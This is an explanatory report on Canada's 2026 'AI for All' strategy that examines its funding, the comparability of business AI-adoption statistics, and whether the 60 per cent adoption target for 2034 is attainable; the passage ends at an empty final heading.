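# AI for All: Canada's 2026 national AI strategy

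## What is AI for All, and how did it come about?

AI for All is Canada's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), the family of computer systems that learn from data to do work such as writing text, reading medical scans or forecasting a harvest. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched it in Toronto on 4 June 2026. It is a five-year plan to get far more Canadians and Canadian businesses using AI, and to bring more of the technology under Canadian ownership and control. Its best-known target runs past those five years: the government wants the AI adoption rate, meaning the share of businesses that tell Statistics Canada they used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months, to climb from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. It also forecasts up to 250,000 new jobs and nearly $200 billion in extra economic output by 2031. (All dollar amounts are Canadian unless marked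 otherwise.)

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. These chips use so much electricity that the industry measures large amounts of compute in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks, from translation to writing computer code. ChatGPT runs on one, and the Toronto company Cohere builds them for businesses and governments. An SME is a small or medium-sized enterprise, which in Canada means one with fewer than 500 employees.

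### From research money to an AI minister

Canada's federal government announced the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy in March 2017, with $125 million for research and talent. It was the first strategy of its kind in the world, according to Digital Journal's *Canada's new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now*. Its core was a program of research chairs, which the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) still manages. Each chair helps a university or institute pay for a professor and a laboratory. The work centres on three National AI Institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Canada had a strength to protect, since Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton did much of the founding work of modern AI at Canadian universities.

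The government renewed its earlier AI strategy in 2021 and did not release a new one until 2026, though it kept funding AI in between. In 2024, Chrystia Freeland, then finance minister, proposed a $2.4 billion package of AI measures, including $2 billion for compute, according to the business news outlet The Logic. A proposed general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

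Carney became prime minister in March 2025, and that May he made Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, the country's first minister of artificial intelligence. In September Solomon appointed 28 people from industry, universities, unions and community groups to a task force to propose ideas for a new strategy. A public consultation followed in October and lasted 30 days, which critics thought was far too short. The Prime Minister's Office says it drew more than 11,000 submissions, and the government published a summary of them in February 2026.

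Solomon had promised the strategy by the end of 2025 but missed that date, and BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (2026) describes the plan as "long-delayed". The government listed the strategy's six headings in its spring economic update on 28 April 2026, but without funding or much detail, as Global News' *What’s in the AI strategy?* (2026) noted at the time. On 3 June, the day before the launch, Hemmadi and McIntyre (2026) reported several of the main sums from a leaked version.

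Carney chose Toronto General Hospital for the launch, a fitting setting because the strategy's first large project is in health care. After touring exhibits of new medical technology there, he told the audience that the question about AI is "will it improve the lives of all Canadians or benefit only a few".

The 2017 program survives inside the new one. AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes AI for All as building on the older strategy while moving the emphasis from research and talent to adoption, sovereignty and infrastructure. The chairs program is due to grow to nearly 200 researchers. (The government puts the present number at 130; Hemmadi and Osman (2026), in *Canada’s new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth*, put it at 143.)

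### The argument and the six pillars

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department in charge, published the full text. The reasoning in ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* goes roughly like this:

- Canadians benefit from AI when they put it to use. Inventing it is not enough, as Canada's own record shows.
- People have to learn to use AI, and they have to trust it before they will. Hence the promises of training, privacy law and safety testing.
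- Use alone does not guarantee that Canadians gain. A firm in Halifax that rents foreign computing power to run a foreign model may become more productive, but its fees leave the country and its data may fall under another country's laws.
- So the government also has to create opportunity (jobs, skills, help for small firms) and sovereignty (computing power, data and companies under Canadian control).

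ISED's short version is that trust makes adoption possible, while opportunity and sovereignty make adoption pay off for Canadians.

The step from trust to adoption is the weakest, at least for business. ISED has good evidence that the public is wary, since Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems in a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. But the same document cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78 per cent of firms that have not adopted AI do not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. ISED calls this "a translation problem" rather than resistance. If that is right, a better privacy law will do little to persuade a roofing contractor to buy AI software, but a working example from another roofing contractor might do a lot. The strategy does fund that kind of practical help. Trust may still matter a great deal for whether voters accept the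 strategy, but the 60 per cent target probably depends more on AI's usefulness.

The plan has six pillars. ISED sorts them under the three principles of trust, opportunity and sovereignty:

1. **Protecting Canadians and safeguarding our democracy** (trust): privacy and online safety laws, and research into AI risks.
2. **Empowering Canadians** (opportunity): free training, and work placements for young people.
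3. **Powering AI adoption for shared prosperity** (opportunity): help for SMEs, and AI in public services.
4. **Building the Canadian sovereign AI foundation** (sovereignty): compute, data and research talent.
5. **Scaling Canadian champions** (sovereignty): growth capital and government contracts for Canadian AI companies.
6. **Building trusted partnerships and global alliances** (trust): joint work with friendly countries, Germany first.

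Five priority sectors cut across the pillars: health and life sciences, energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics.

### What a strategy is in law

AI for All is a statement of intent and is not legally binding. A company that ignores it breaks no rule, and a student who never receives the promised "AI agent" (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) has no legal claim against the government. This cabinet or the next can rewrite any part of it, and ISED says it will keep reviewing and updating the plan because the technology moves faster than any strategy can anticipate.

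The government needs Parliament to turn the strategy's intentions into obligations. New rules for companies require a bill, which the House of Commons and the Senate must both pass before it receives royal assent. The AI and Data Act lapsed before completing this process, and Bill C-36, the privacy bill that followed the strategy's launch in June 2026, must go through it too. New spending also requires a vote, because the government may not draw on the federal treasury without Parliament's authority.

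The government tabled Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It includes financial backing for 500 MW of domestic computing capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). It also includes $1 billion for AI in the public service, according to Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*. Both were proposals when the budget was tabled, because Parliament has to approve the spending.

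Ministers do not need a new vote to spend money that Parliament has already approved, choose Canadian suppliers or sign agreements with other governments. Other promises depend on people outside the federal government's control. The provinces are responsible for schools, universities and hospitals, so putting AI lessons in classrooms or shortening emergency-room waits requires their cooperation.

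The wording of each promise also matters. An auditor can check a promise like "Canada will invest $50 million". But it would be hard for ISED to break its promises to "explore mechanisms" for getting people to reinvest their gains from technology companies, to "assess" training for mid-career workers, and to "work on" the labelling of AI-generated content, because they don't commit it to a specific result.

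### How much of the money is new?

Ten lines in the strategy carry a price and look, at first sight, like new money.

| Line | $ million | What it pays for |
|---|---:|---|
| Compute Access Fund | 700 | Helps SMEs pay for computing power; tops up an existing $300 million |
| Regional AI Initiative | 500 | Helps firms adopt and sell AI; tops up an existing $200 million |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | 500 | New fund to invest in AI companies |
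| AI Missions Program | 200 | First mission, in health care |
| National AI Institutes | 130 | Turning research into businesses |
| Health Sector Data Space | 100 | Linking health datasets for research |
| VITAL | 100 | Extending a hospital data platform to five more provinces |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | Research on AI risks, and tests of AI models |
| Creative Technology Program | 50 | Helping artists and other creators use AI |
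| CanCode | 30 | Digital skills for schoolchildren and teachers |
| **Total** | **2,360** | |

The $2.36 billion total is consistent with press reports. CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026), a repost of a Globe and Mail report, cites "more than $2.3-billion in new spending", and BetaKit reports $2.3 billion.

However, one of the ten lines, CanCode's $30 million, was already public. Hemmadi and Osman trace it to the spring economic update, and Actua (2026), a youth digital education organisation, welcomed the renewal on 29 April, five weeks before the launch. Without CanCode the sum is $2.33 billion, so the press figure of "more than $2.3 billion" fits whether or not the reporters counted it. The other nine lines appear to be new in June, although several enlarge existing programs.

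Some published totals are higher. iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) gives $2.86 billion after leaving out "the money Ottawa already announced". The extra $500 million comes from LIFT, a program of the Business Development Bank of Canada, a federally owned lender to small business. The bank announced LIFT in April, so it should not count as new money. The article's grand total of $6.6 billion combines old and new funding.

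In his launch speech, Carney promised "nearly $350 million" to expand the three institutes, increase research and recruit talent, according to the Prime Minister's Office transcript in *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*. The strategy text does not include that figure. It has only the $130 million for turning research into businesses, and gives no amount for the extra research chairs. If Carney's figure includes the $130 million, the table is short by almost $220 million and the new money comes to about $2.55 billion. If the two are separate, the total is closer to $2.7 billion. The text also gives no cost for some of the most visible promises: the public supercomputer, the national literacy initiative and the AI agents for students. The $2.33 billion that can be added up from the document is therefore best read as a minimum.

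The total also includes $1 billion for two programs that could return some of their money to the treasury. The Tech Growth Fund will sometimes buy shares in companies, and the Regional AI Initiative offers what Hemmadi and Osman call "loan-like funding", from $125,000 to $5 million per project. Announced money can also take a while to reach recipients. By May 2026, the Compute Access Fund had awarded $66 million of its first $300 million to 44 projects (Government of Canada, 2026). Applicants wanted more than the fund had to give, yet most of the first $300 million had not been awarded when the government promised another $700 million.

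Around the new lines sits a larger body of older money, which the strategy counts on but did not create:

- more than $2 billion for compute, which goes back to Freeland's 2024 package;
- $1.75 billion to draw private investors into young companies, from Budget 2025;
- $1.7 billion to attract talent from abroad, in all fields, also from Budget 2025;
- $159 million for protecting intellectual property and $50 million for a better federal job-matching site, from the same budget;
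- the $500 million LIFT program, from April 2026.

The government may also use the Canada Strong Fund, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) that it announced in Department of Finance Canada's *Spring Economic Update 2026* (2026) with $25 billion over three years. The fund is meant to invest across the whole economy, from mines to telecommunications, and the strategy reserves none of it for AI, so totals for AI funding should not include the $25 billion.

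### Main steps since the launch, to early December 2026

- **4 June:** Carney launches AI for All at Toronto General Hospital.
- **June:** The government introduces Bill C-36, to replace the privacy rules for private business.
- **8 July:** CanCode's $30 million fifth phase opens for applications, the Government of Canada (2026) announces.
- **Mid-September:** Carney courts investors in Toronto, as told by Jones (2026), in *Carney pitches Canada's AI for All strategy to global investors*.
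- **Mid-September:** Solomon grades his year's work at the ALL IN conference, as told by Hogg (2026), in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*.
- **2 October:** The Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, begins.
- **5 November:** The government tables Budget 2026, with money for computing capacity and for AI in the public service.

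## How far behind is Canada in using AI?

ISED's case for the strategy rests on the claim that Canadians helped invent modern AI but Canadian businesses have been slow to use it. Canadian businesses are broadly behind those in northern Europe, but it is much less clear that they are behind those in the United States. ISED also makes the gap look wider than it is by comparing a very low Canadian figure with European figures that measure something else. A week after the launch, Statistics Canada published a new adoption rate of 19.2 per cent, making the strategy's main Canadian figure of 12 per cent out of date.

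### The 12 per cent, and what happened next

The 12 per cent figure comes from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2025). In April and early May 2025, the agency surveyed a random sample of businesses with employees. It received 9,103 replies, weighted them to represent all such businesses, and estimated that 12.2 per cent used AI, double the 6.1 per cent of a year earlier.

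ISED describes this share as "rising to 14.5 percent planning to do so by mid-2026". The 14.5 per cent comes from a different round of the survey, reported in Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025). In July and August 2025, 9,494 businesses answered questions about their plans for the next 12 months. Bryan, Sood and Johnston (2024), in an analysis of the same title, had already cautioned against comparing spring and summer results directly. Plans have also been a poor guide to use. In summer 2024, 10.6 per cent of businesses planned to use AI, and the next spring 12.2 per cent reported having used it. In summer 2025, 14.5 per cent planned to use it, and the next spring 19.2 per cent reported having done so.

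That last figure is from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada*, which covers 9,251 businesses and came out on 11 June 2026. The adoption rate has therefore tripled in two years. By summer 2026, 25.2 per cent of businesses planned to use AI in the year ahead, according to HRD's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook*.

This series may be about to end. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) describes the summer 2026 round as Statistics Canada's final business survey, and the agency will publish AI statistics from a new program, TechStat, starting in 2027. Anyone tracking the 60 per cent target will need to check whether TechStat uses the same question.

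### Europe's figures cover different firms

ISED writes that about 8 per cent of Canadian SMEs have adopted AI, compared with 18 per cent in France, 26 per cent in Germany and 29 to 42 per cent in the Nordic countries.

The European numbers match official statistics for 2025. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) gives 25.97 per cent for Germany, and Lefebvre (2026), in *Information and Communication Technologies in Businesses in 2025*, gives 18 per cent for France. For the Nordic countries, The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* lists Denmark at 42 per cent, Finland at 37.8 and Sweden at 35. (The 29 per cent at the bottom of ISED's range presumably belongs to Norway or Iceland, which are outside the EU.)

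The EU statistics cover all firms with ten or more staff, so none of these rates is specific to SMEs. The biggest firms use AI far more than the rest. In France, 58 per cent of companies with 250 or more employees use it. Among German firms with 10 to 49 staff, the rate is 23 per cent.

The 8 per cent figure for Canadian SMEs is harder to trace because ISED names no source beside it. It can't come from the same survey as the national rate of 12 per cent. SMEs make up 99 per cent of Canadian businesses, according to Arts Incubator's *Canada is a global leader in building AI*, so if only 8 per cent of them used AI, the national rate would be about 9 per cent even if every large company used it. Future Skills Centre's *Bridging the AI skills gap in small and medium-sized organizations in Canada* (2026) uses Statistics Canada's 12.2 per cent as its low estimate for SMEs, which is more plausible.

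The survey questions also differ: a French firm counts as a user if it has at least one AI technology, while a Canadian firm counts only if it used AI to produce goods or deliver services. A firm that uses a chatbot only to draft job advertisements would probably answer yes in France but might well answer no in Canada.

The size cut-off probably matters less than one would expect. Leaving out the smallest firms usually raises an adoption rate, but it would, if anything, lower Canada's. In spring 2026, 19.9 per cent of Canadian businesses with one to four employees used AI, slightly more than the national average.

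A fairer comparison is 12 per cent for Canada in spring 2025 against 20 per cent for the EU that year, though some unknown part of the difference is due to wording. Canada reached 19 per cent a year later, so it may be about a year behind the EU average and much further behind Denmark. A study by the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, found that 4.7 per cent of Canadian companies with ten or more staff used AI at the end of 2021, The Logic reported, compared with 7.7 per cent in the EU that year. Canada's rate was roughly three-fifths of the EU's in both 2021 and 2025, so it has grown about as fast as the EU's but has not caught up.

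ISED's comparison of business use leaves out the United States, but its paper for the G7, *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, includes it. The paper puts business adoption in 2025 at 20.5 per cent in the United Kingdom, 12.2 per cent in Canada and 9.25 per cent in the United States. The American figure most likely comes from the Census Bureau's business survey, whose questions were worded similarly to Canada's but covered the previous two weeks instead of the previous year. The shorter period would lower the American rate, so Canada's lead may not be real, but these figures give no sign that Canadian firms trail American ones.

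### Individual Canadians are closer to the front

The strategy's other ranking places Canada 15th in the world for AI use by individuals, at 37 per cent. This matches Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or other content) in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft used anonymous usage data from its own products rather than a survey, and adjusted the data for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population.

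Canada's 37.3 per cent is well below the United Arab Emirates (70.1) and Norway (48.6), but above the United States (31.3), Denmark (31.2) and Germany (31.1). Denmark has the EU's highest rate of business use but trails Canada in use by people, so a country's rank for use by people is a poor guide to its rank for use by businesses.

Canadians use AI at work about as much as Europeans do. Statistics Canada found that 22 per cent of workers used generative AI on the job in the year to mid-2025 (HRD, *Generative AI use at work nearly doubled in a year*). In the EU, 15.1 per cent of all people, including those without jobs, used AI at work in 2025 (Euronews, 2026). If about two-thirds of people there have jobs, that is about 23 per cent of workers. Canadian use has since risen to 35.9 per cent of workers in the year to March 2026 (Canadian HR Reporter, *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*).

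### Why other surveys find much higher rates

Surveys of Canadian businesses from about the same time report rates of AI use from 12 to 93 per cent. Western Standard reported on a survey for the federal Privacy Commissioner, and Digital Watch's *Most Canadian businesses adopt AI but few see clear returns* describes one by the consulting firm KPMG. The Canadian Federation of Independent Business (CFIB), a small-business lobby group, published its own survey in *SMEs Digital transformation journey* (2025). Future Skills Centre cites results from Microsoft and the Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC). *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (Chawla and Arnburg, 2026), a paper from the central bank, analyses answers that business leaders gave in December 2025.

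| Survey | Who answered | What counts as use | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Statistics Canada, spring 2025 | 9,103 businesses with employees | Producing goods or delivering services | 12 |
| Privacy Commissioner, 2025 | Business representatives | Business operations | 16 |
| CFIB, 2025 | SMEs | Any generative AI (18% use it daily) | 41 |
| Chawla and Arnburg, December 2025 | 314 firms | Producing goods or delivering services, including pilots and very infrequent use | 58 |
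| BDC, 2024 | SMEs | Any AI, before and after hearing examples | 39, then 66 |
| Microsoft | SMEs | A broad range of AI tools | 71 |
| KPMG Canada, 2025 | 753 business leaders | Some adoption of generative AI | 93 |

When BDC asked small firms whether they used AI, 39 per cent said yes. The share rose to 66 per cent once BDC gave them examples, so more than a quarter of the firms seem to have been using AI without thinking of it as AI.

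Chawla and Arnburg show that the measured rate of AI use depends heavily on how much use is counted. Their question is worded almost the same as Statistics Canada's, but firms answer on a scale instead of yes or no. Eight per cent of firms reported significant use, 21 per cent reported moderate use, and 29 per cent were experimenting, running pilots or using AI very infrequently. A manager whose staff have tried a chatbot twice might choose the lowest level of use on a scale but answer no to a yes-or-no question. The sample also leans towards larger firms, with 59 per cent having 20 or more employees, compared with about 9 per cent of all Canadian businesses.

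Survey results also depend on how respondents are recruited. The OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, surveyed small and medium-sized businesses in 12 countries, including Canada, and found that 61 per cent used AI. Official statistics for OECD countries put the rate at 17 per cent for small firms and 30 per cent for medium-sized ones. Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI* explains that the OECD recruited respondents through online platforms, so its sample consisted of businesses that were more digital than most.

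The results for regular use are closer together. Chawla and Arnburg's moderate and significant users add up to 29 per cent. McIntyre (2026), in *BDC launches programs to test Canadian AI tools in small businesses*, reported in November that 69 per cent of SMEs in a newer BDC survey rarely or never use AI, which leaves 31 per cent. Statistics Canada's figure is 19 per cent. A reasonable guess is that between a fifth and a third of Canadian businesses used AI regularly in 2026, and that many more had tried it.

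### What holds Canadian firms back?

ISED attributes the gap mainly to people's attitudes and skills, writing that "low literacy and low trust are the binding constraints". Its main evidence is the study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which surveyed more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries, about 1,000 per country, in late 2024 and early 2025. Canada ranked 42nd for trust and 44th for AI training and literacy. Only 24 per cent of Canadians reported any AI training, and fewer than four in ten said they had moderate or high knowledge of AI.

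Those are poor results, but they come from a survey of the public, not firms, and people rated their own knowledge. People in emerging economies tended to report more trust and more training than people in rich ones, so we should expect most rich countries to rank fairly low. Canada's place near the bottom is weak evidence that Canadians trust AI much less than Germans or Danes do.

Businesses themselves give another reason: 78 per cent of those with no plans to use AI see no relevance for it in what they sell. These firms made up two-thirds of all businesses in summer 2025. Only 11.3 per cent of them mentioned a lack of knowledge about AI, and 8.1 per cent mentioned privacy or security. Chawla and Arnburg also found that most firms with no plans said AI was not useful to them, even though 70 per cent of the business leaders in the full sample used it themselves in a typical week. Similarly,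 56 per cent of workers who don't use generative AI said it did not apply to their jobs, according to Friesen (2026), in *StatCan’s first AI workforce survey*.

ISED could reply that a firm which knows little about AI will think it irrelevant. RBC, the bank, makes that argument and calls the problem an "imagination gap". Recent data give the argument some support. Multiplying the shares together shows that about 52 per cent of all businesses had no plans to use AI and thought it irrelevant in summer 2025, compared with about 42 per cent a year later. Few of those firms can have changed what they sell in a year, so many of the earlier answers must have reflected what owners knew about AI, or what the tools could do then. Other firms may have been right that AI was of little use to them. In a Deloitte survey that Global News' *‘Not a magic wand’* (2026) covered in December, only 23 per cent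 of businesses using AI said their costs had gone down.

Distrust seems to matter more for firms that are closer to using AI. Statistics Canada found that 13.4 per cent of all businesses in spring 2026 named cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier, a larger share than named cost. Among businesses with 100 or more employees, the share was 30 per cent. Better privacy law might therefore help a hospital supplier or a bank make more use of AI.

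Industry mix explains part of the national rate, because a country with many farms and builders will have a lower average. In spring 2026, 42.3 per cent of businesses in information and culture and 40.4 per cent in finance used AI, compared with 9.2 per cent in construction and 4.5 per cent in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. But Canada also trails France in the industry where Canadian AI use is highest. In spring 2025, 35.6 per cent of Canada's information and cultural businesses used AI, while Lefebvre gives 59 per cent for French companies in information and communication that year.

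The number of small firms in Canada explains the gap even less well. According to ISED's blueprint, larger firms in Canada are about 1.9 times as likely as smaller ones to use AI, compared with about 2.9 times in Germany and 3.9 times in France. Canada's larger companies may be the bigger problem. In spring 2026, 27.8 per cent of those with 100 or more employees used AI, less than half the French rate a year earlier for companies with 250 or more. The surveys used different size classes and questions, but this probably doesn't account for a 30-point difference. The strategy still aims most of its adoption support at small and medium-sized firms.

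Weak investment is a plausible cause of low AI use, but it could equally be a result. The Bank of Canada found that about 70 per cent of businesses expected AI to make no material difference to their capital spending in 2026, but that includes firms that don't use AI and so have nothing to buy. Since a chatbot subscription needs hardly any capital, low investment would better explain why so few firms have built AI deep into their operations than why most report no use at all.

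Weak competition is the hardest explanation to test. A firm with few rivals has less reason to try anything new, but neither Statistics Canada nor the Bank of Canada included a lack of competitive pressure as an option when asking firms why they didn't use AI. The best argument for this explanation is that Canada was already behind in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Angus Lockhart, who wrote the Dais study, told The Logic that low uptake continued "a trend that has been plaguing Canada for a long time". Long-standing low investment and sheltered markets fit that history better than distrust of AI does.

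## Can business adoption rise from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034?

Business adoption will probably reach 60 per cent by 2034 if Statistics Canada keeps counting users the way it has. Adoption rose by seven points in the year to spring 2026, and meeting the target requires only about five more points a year. Most of the rise to 60 per cent would probably happen without the strategy, whose loans and grants can directly reach only a small share of Canadian businesses. The main risk is that growth slows, because two in five businesses say AI is not relevant to them.

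### What exactly is the target?

ISED words the target in two ways. In its list of outcomes, it promises to raise business adoption "from 12 percent today to 60 percent by 2034". It later promises that by 2034, 60 per cent of businesses, "particularly SMEs, will have adopted AI tools".

The 12 per cent figure counts only businesses that used AI in the past 12 months, while the 60 per cent target covers businesses that "will have adopted AI tools" by 2034. A firm that buys a chatbot subscription in 2029 and cancels it in 2030 would fit the target's wording but would not count as a user in the 2034 survey.

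The strategy does not say which survey will be used to judge whether the target is met, and Statistics Canada has ended the survey that produced the 12 per cent figure. Its replacement, as described in Statistics Canada's *TechStat*, will also cover what businesses gain from AI and how it changes jobs. If the new survey defines AI use more broadly, the measured rate could jump without any firm changing what it does.

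The choice of measure could decide whether adoption reaches 60 per cent. BDC already counted 30 per cent of SMEs as AI users in 2025. In December of that year, 58 per cent of surveyed firms were users on a count that included pilots and very infrequent use, so the government could come close to 60 per cent just by choosing a definition that broad.

The strategy runs to 2031, and several of its other promises fall due that year, but it sets no interim target for business adoption before 2034. If adoption is on course to rise from 12 to 60 per cent by then, it should be at roughly 40 to 44 per cent in spring 2031.

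### How fast does adoption have to grow?

The share of businesses using AI has to rise by 48 percentage points in the nine years from spring 2025 to spring 2034. That is an average of about 5.3 points a year, or compound growth of about 20 per cent a year.

Adoption of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, faster towards the middle and slowly again when only the holdouts are left. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the odds of use (users divided by non-users) grow by the same percentage every year. The odds are 12/88, or about 0.14, at 12 per cent adoption and 60/40, or 1.5, at 60 per cent. To get from one to the other in nine years, they must grow 11-fold, or about 30 per cent a year.

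Business adoption in Canada has been growing much faster than the target requires. It rose from 6.1 per cent in 2024 to 12.2 per cent in 2025 and 19.2 per cent in 2026. The odds of adoption (the share of businesses using AI divided by the share not using it) therefore grew by 114 per cent in the first year and 71 per cent in the second. Going from 19.2 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034 takes 5.1 percentage points a year, or growth in the odds of about 26 per cent a year.

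Adoption will probably still be on course at the next reading. The S-curve requires about 23 per cent by spring 2027, and HRD reports that 25.2 per cent of businesses planned in summer 2026 to use AI over the following year. In the two previous years, more businesses ended up using AI than had planned to. Forecasters have also been too cautious. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce projected 17 to 18 per cent for 2026, according to Medicine Hat & District Chamber of Commerce's *The Big Questions about AI and Canadian Business*.

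The European Union's adoption rate rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2025, so the odds of adoption grew by about 32 per cent a year. Canada could reach its target at a somewhat slower pace, but it would have to sustain that pace for eight years instead of four. The target is also well above the EU's highest national rate in 2025, which was Denmark's 42 per cent. At the required pace, Canada would reach Denmark's 2025 level around the start of 2031.

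How far the trend carries Canada depends on how one extends it. The chamber's research arm published two S-curves and a straight line in Business Data Lab's *Canada’s Economy Is Fragile* (2025). On the slower curve, the share of businesses using AI after *t* years is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.40 × (*t* − 5.69)))

The 5.69 is the number of years until half of businesses use AI, and the 0.40 is the growth rate, which raises the odds that a business uses AI by 49 per cent a year. If the count starts in 2024, when the lab made the projection, the curve gives 18.6 per cent for 2026, close to the 19.2 per cent Statistics Canada found.

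| Assumption about growth | Rate in spring 2034 (%) | First spring at 60% or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| Straight line that Business Data Lab fitted to data for 2021–2025 | 36 | 2044 |
| Growth in the odds keeps slowing as it did in 2025–26 | 44 | Never |
| Seven more points every year | 75 | 2032 |
| Business Data Lab's slower S-curve | 85 | 2031 |
| Odds keep growing by 71 per cent a year | 95 | 2030 |

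The straight line is already too low, since it gives 15.5 per cent for 2026. The last row is surely too high. The second row deserves the most attention, because growth in the odds slowed between the two years. If it keeps slowing in the same proportion (measured in logarithms), adoption levels off at about 46 per cent. But this estimate rests on only two years of growth, and a small change in either would move it a lot.

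Adoption could also plateau because some businesses may never use AI. The S-curves in the table assume that every business eventually will, but in spring 2026, 40.0 per cent of businesses told Statistics Canada that AI was not relevant to them. If none of them ever changed their minds, every other business would have to use AI to reach 60 per cent. Many probably will change their minds, since the share of businesses with no plans to use AI because they see no relevance in it fell by about ten points in the year to summer 2026. If only half of the 40 per cent ever change their minds, the ratio of users to remaining potential users has to grow by about 32 per cent a year to reach the target. It grew by about 75 per cent in the last year.

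Reaching 60 per cent depends much more on very small firms, such as cafés, dental offices and two-person renovation companies, than on banks or car-parts makers. Only about 13 per cent of Canadian businesses with employees have 20 or more of them. Even if all of those used AI, about 54 per cent of the smaller ones would also have to use it to reach the target. About 20 per cent of businesses with one to four employees use it now.

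If the adoption rate keeps rising by seven points a year, it will reach 60 per cent by 2034 without any contribution from the strategy. If growth keeps slowing, the strategy will have to add about 16 points by then. Canada has more than a million businesses with employees, so more than 160,000 that would not otherwise use AI would have to adopt it.

### What help can a firm get?

#### LIFT loans

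LIFT ("Lead with Innovation and Focus on Technology") is BDC's $500 million loan program. It opened on 24 April 2026, six weeks before the strategy, which then adopted it as one of its main tools for small business. BDC (2026) hopes to help more than 1,000 SMEs with it, an average of up to $500,000 each.

A firm begins by telling BDC, through an online form, its annual sales, its industry, the project it has in mind and whether it already has a productivity plan. Consultants then help the firm work out where AI would be worth using, and BDC lends it between $25,000 and $5 million for the project. The loan can pay for software, data systems and cybersecurity, as well as robots and other advanced equipment.

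Syllogistic Software, a vendor, lists separate loan terms for the two kinds of project. Loans for AI, data or cybersecurity can be up to $2 million and run for up to six years, and borrowers can defer principal payments for the first 12 months. Loans for automation and equipment start at $350,000 and can run for 12 years, with a two-year deferral of principal.

Reports differ on whether businesses that borrow from BDC's AI loan program have to buy Canadian. McIntyre's (2026) *BDC launches $500M loan program to help small businesses adopt AI* states that a project needs at least one Canadian component, such as software or hardware developed in the country. BetaKit's *BDC’s new $500-million loan program will help smaller businesses adopt AI* describes Canadian suppliers as optional, with a 2.25 per cent interest rate as an incentive to choose them.

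A food wholesaler with $3 million in sales might borrow $100,000 for software to forecast its orders. At 2.25 per cent, it would pay about $2,250 in interest in the first year, then repay about $20,000 of principal a year for five years. If better forecasts cut its spoiled stock by $40,000 a year, the project is clearly worthwhile. If they save only $5,000 a year, the firm loses money even at the low rate. This is probably why BDC advises firms before lending to them.

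The smallest firms are mostly ineligible. BDC's form sets a minimum of $1 million in annual sales for one financing option and $5 million for another. A café with three employees may well fall below both, and it has little need for a loan to pay for a chatbot subscription.

#### The Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative

Firms apply to this program through the federal development agency for their region, such as the one for southern Ontario or the one for Quebec. Only part of the money supports adoption, because the program also helps AI companies get products to market.

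Even if every project received the minimum of $125,000, the strategy's $500 million would cover only 4,000 projects. A manufacturer that wants cameras to spot defects on its production line is more likely to use this funding than a shop is.

Regional delivery could still be useful because AI use is uneven. In spring 2026, 21.0 per cent of urban businesses used AI, compared with 9.9 per cent of rural ones. An agency with staff in northern Ontario or rural Manitoba may find firms that a national program would miss. But the rural rate has tripled since 2024, growing as fast as the urban rate, so rural firms are adopting AI without much special help.

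#### The assessment tool

ISED promises to support an "AI Literacy and Adoption Assessment tool" and other online resources for small firms. Owners would use the tool to assess how ready their business is, identify tasks AI might help with, gauge the likely effects and find a suitable program. TechHelp's *$2.3 billion in AI funding*, a vendor's guide for small businesses, describes the readiness resources as still in development.

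The online tool sounds like the least expensive item on the list and may turn out to be the most important for the target. It can serve 100,000 firms almost as easily as 1,000, and it addresses the most common reason businesses don't use AI, which is that their owners see no use for it. To change their minds, it would have to suggest specific uses, such as drafting a roofer's quotes from photographs of a roof. A readiness score of 43 out of 100 would not help. The tool would also struggle to reach these owners, because people who think AI has nothing to do with their business are the least likely to take a quiz about it.

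#### Tax measures

The Scientific Research and Experimental Development (SR&ED) tax credit returns part of what a company spends on research. A firm can claim it for work on a technical problem, such as developing a model to recognise diseased fruit when no existing product works well enough. Buying a ready-made AI product doesn't qualify, so the credit does little for the typical small firm adopting AI.

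The Productivity Super-Deduction, a Budget 2025 measure, lets businesses deduct the cost of certain equipment from their taxable income sooner, in some cases all in the first year. The benefit is only in the timing because, despite the name, a firm cannot deduct more than it spent. It is worth most to profitable companies that buy a lot of machinery or computers. A firm that pays a monthly fee for software can already deduct the fee as an ordinary expense.

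Both measures predate the strategy, so if they increase adoption, some of that increase is probably already included in the rise to 19.2 per cent.

### Does this kind of support work?

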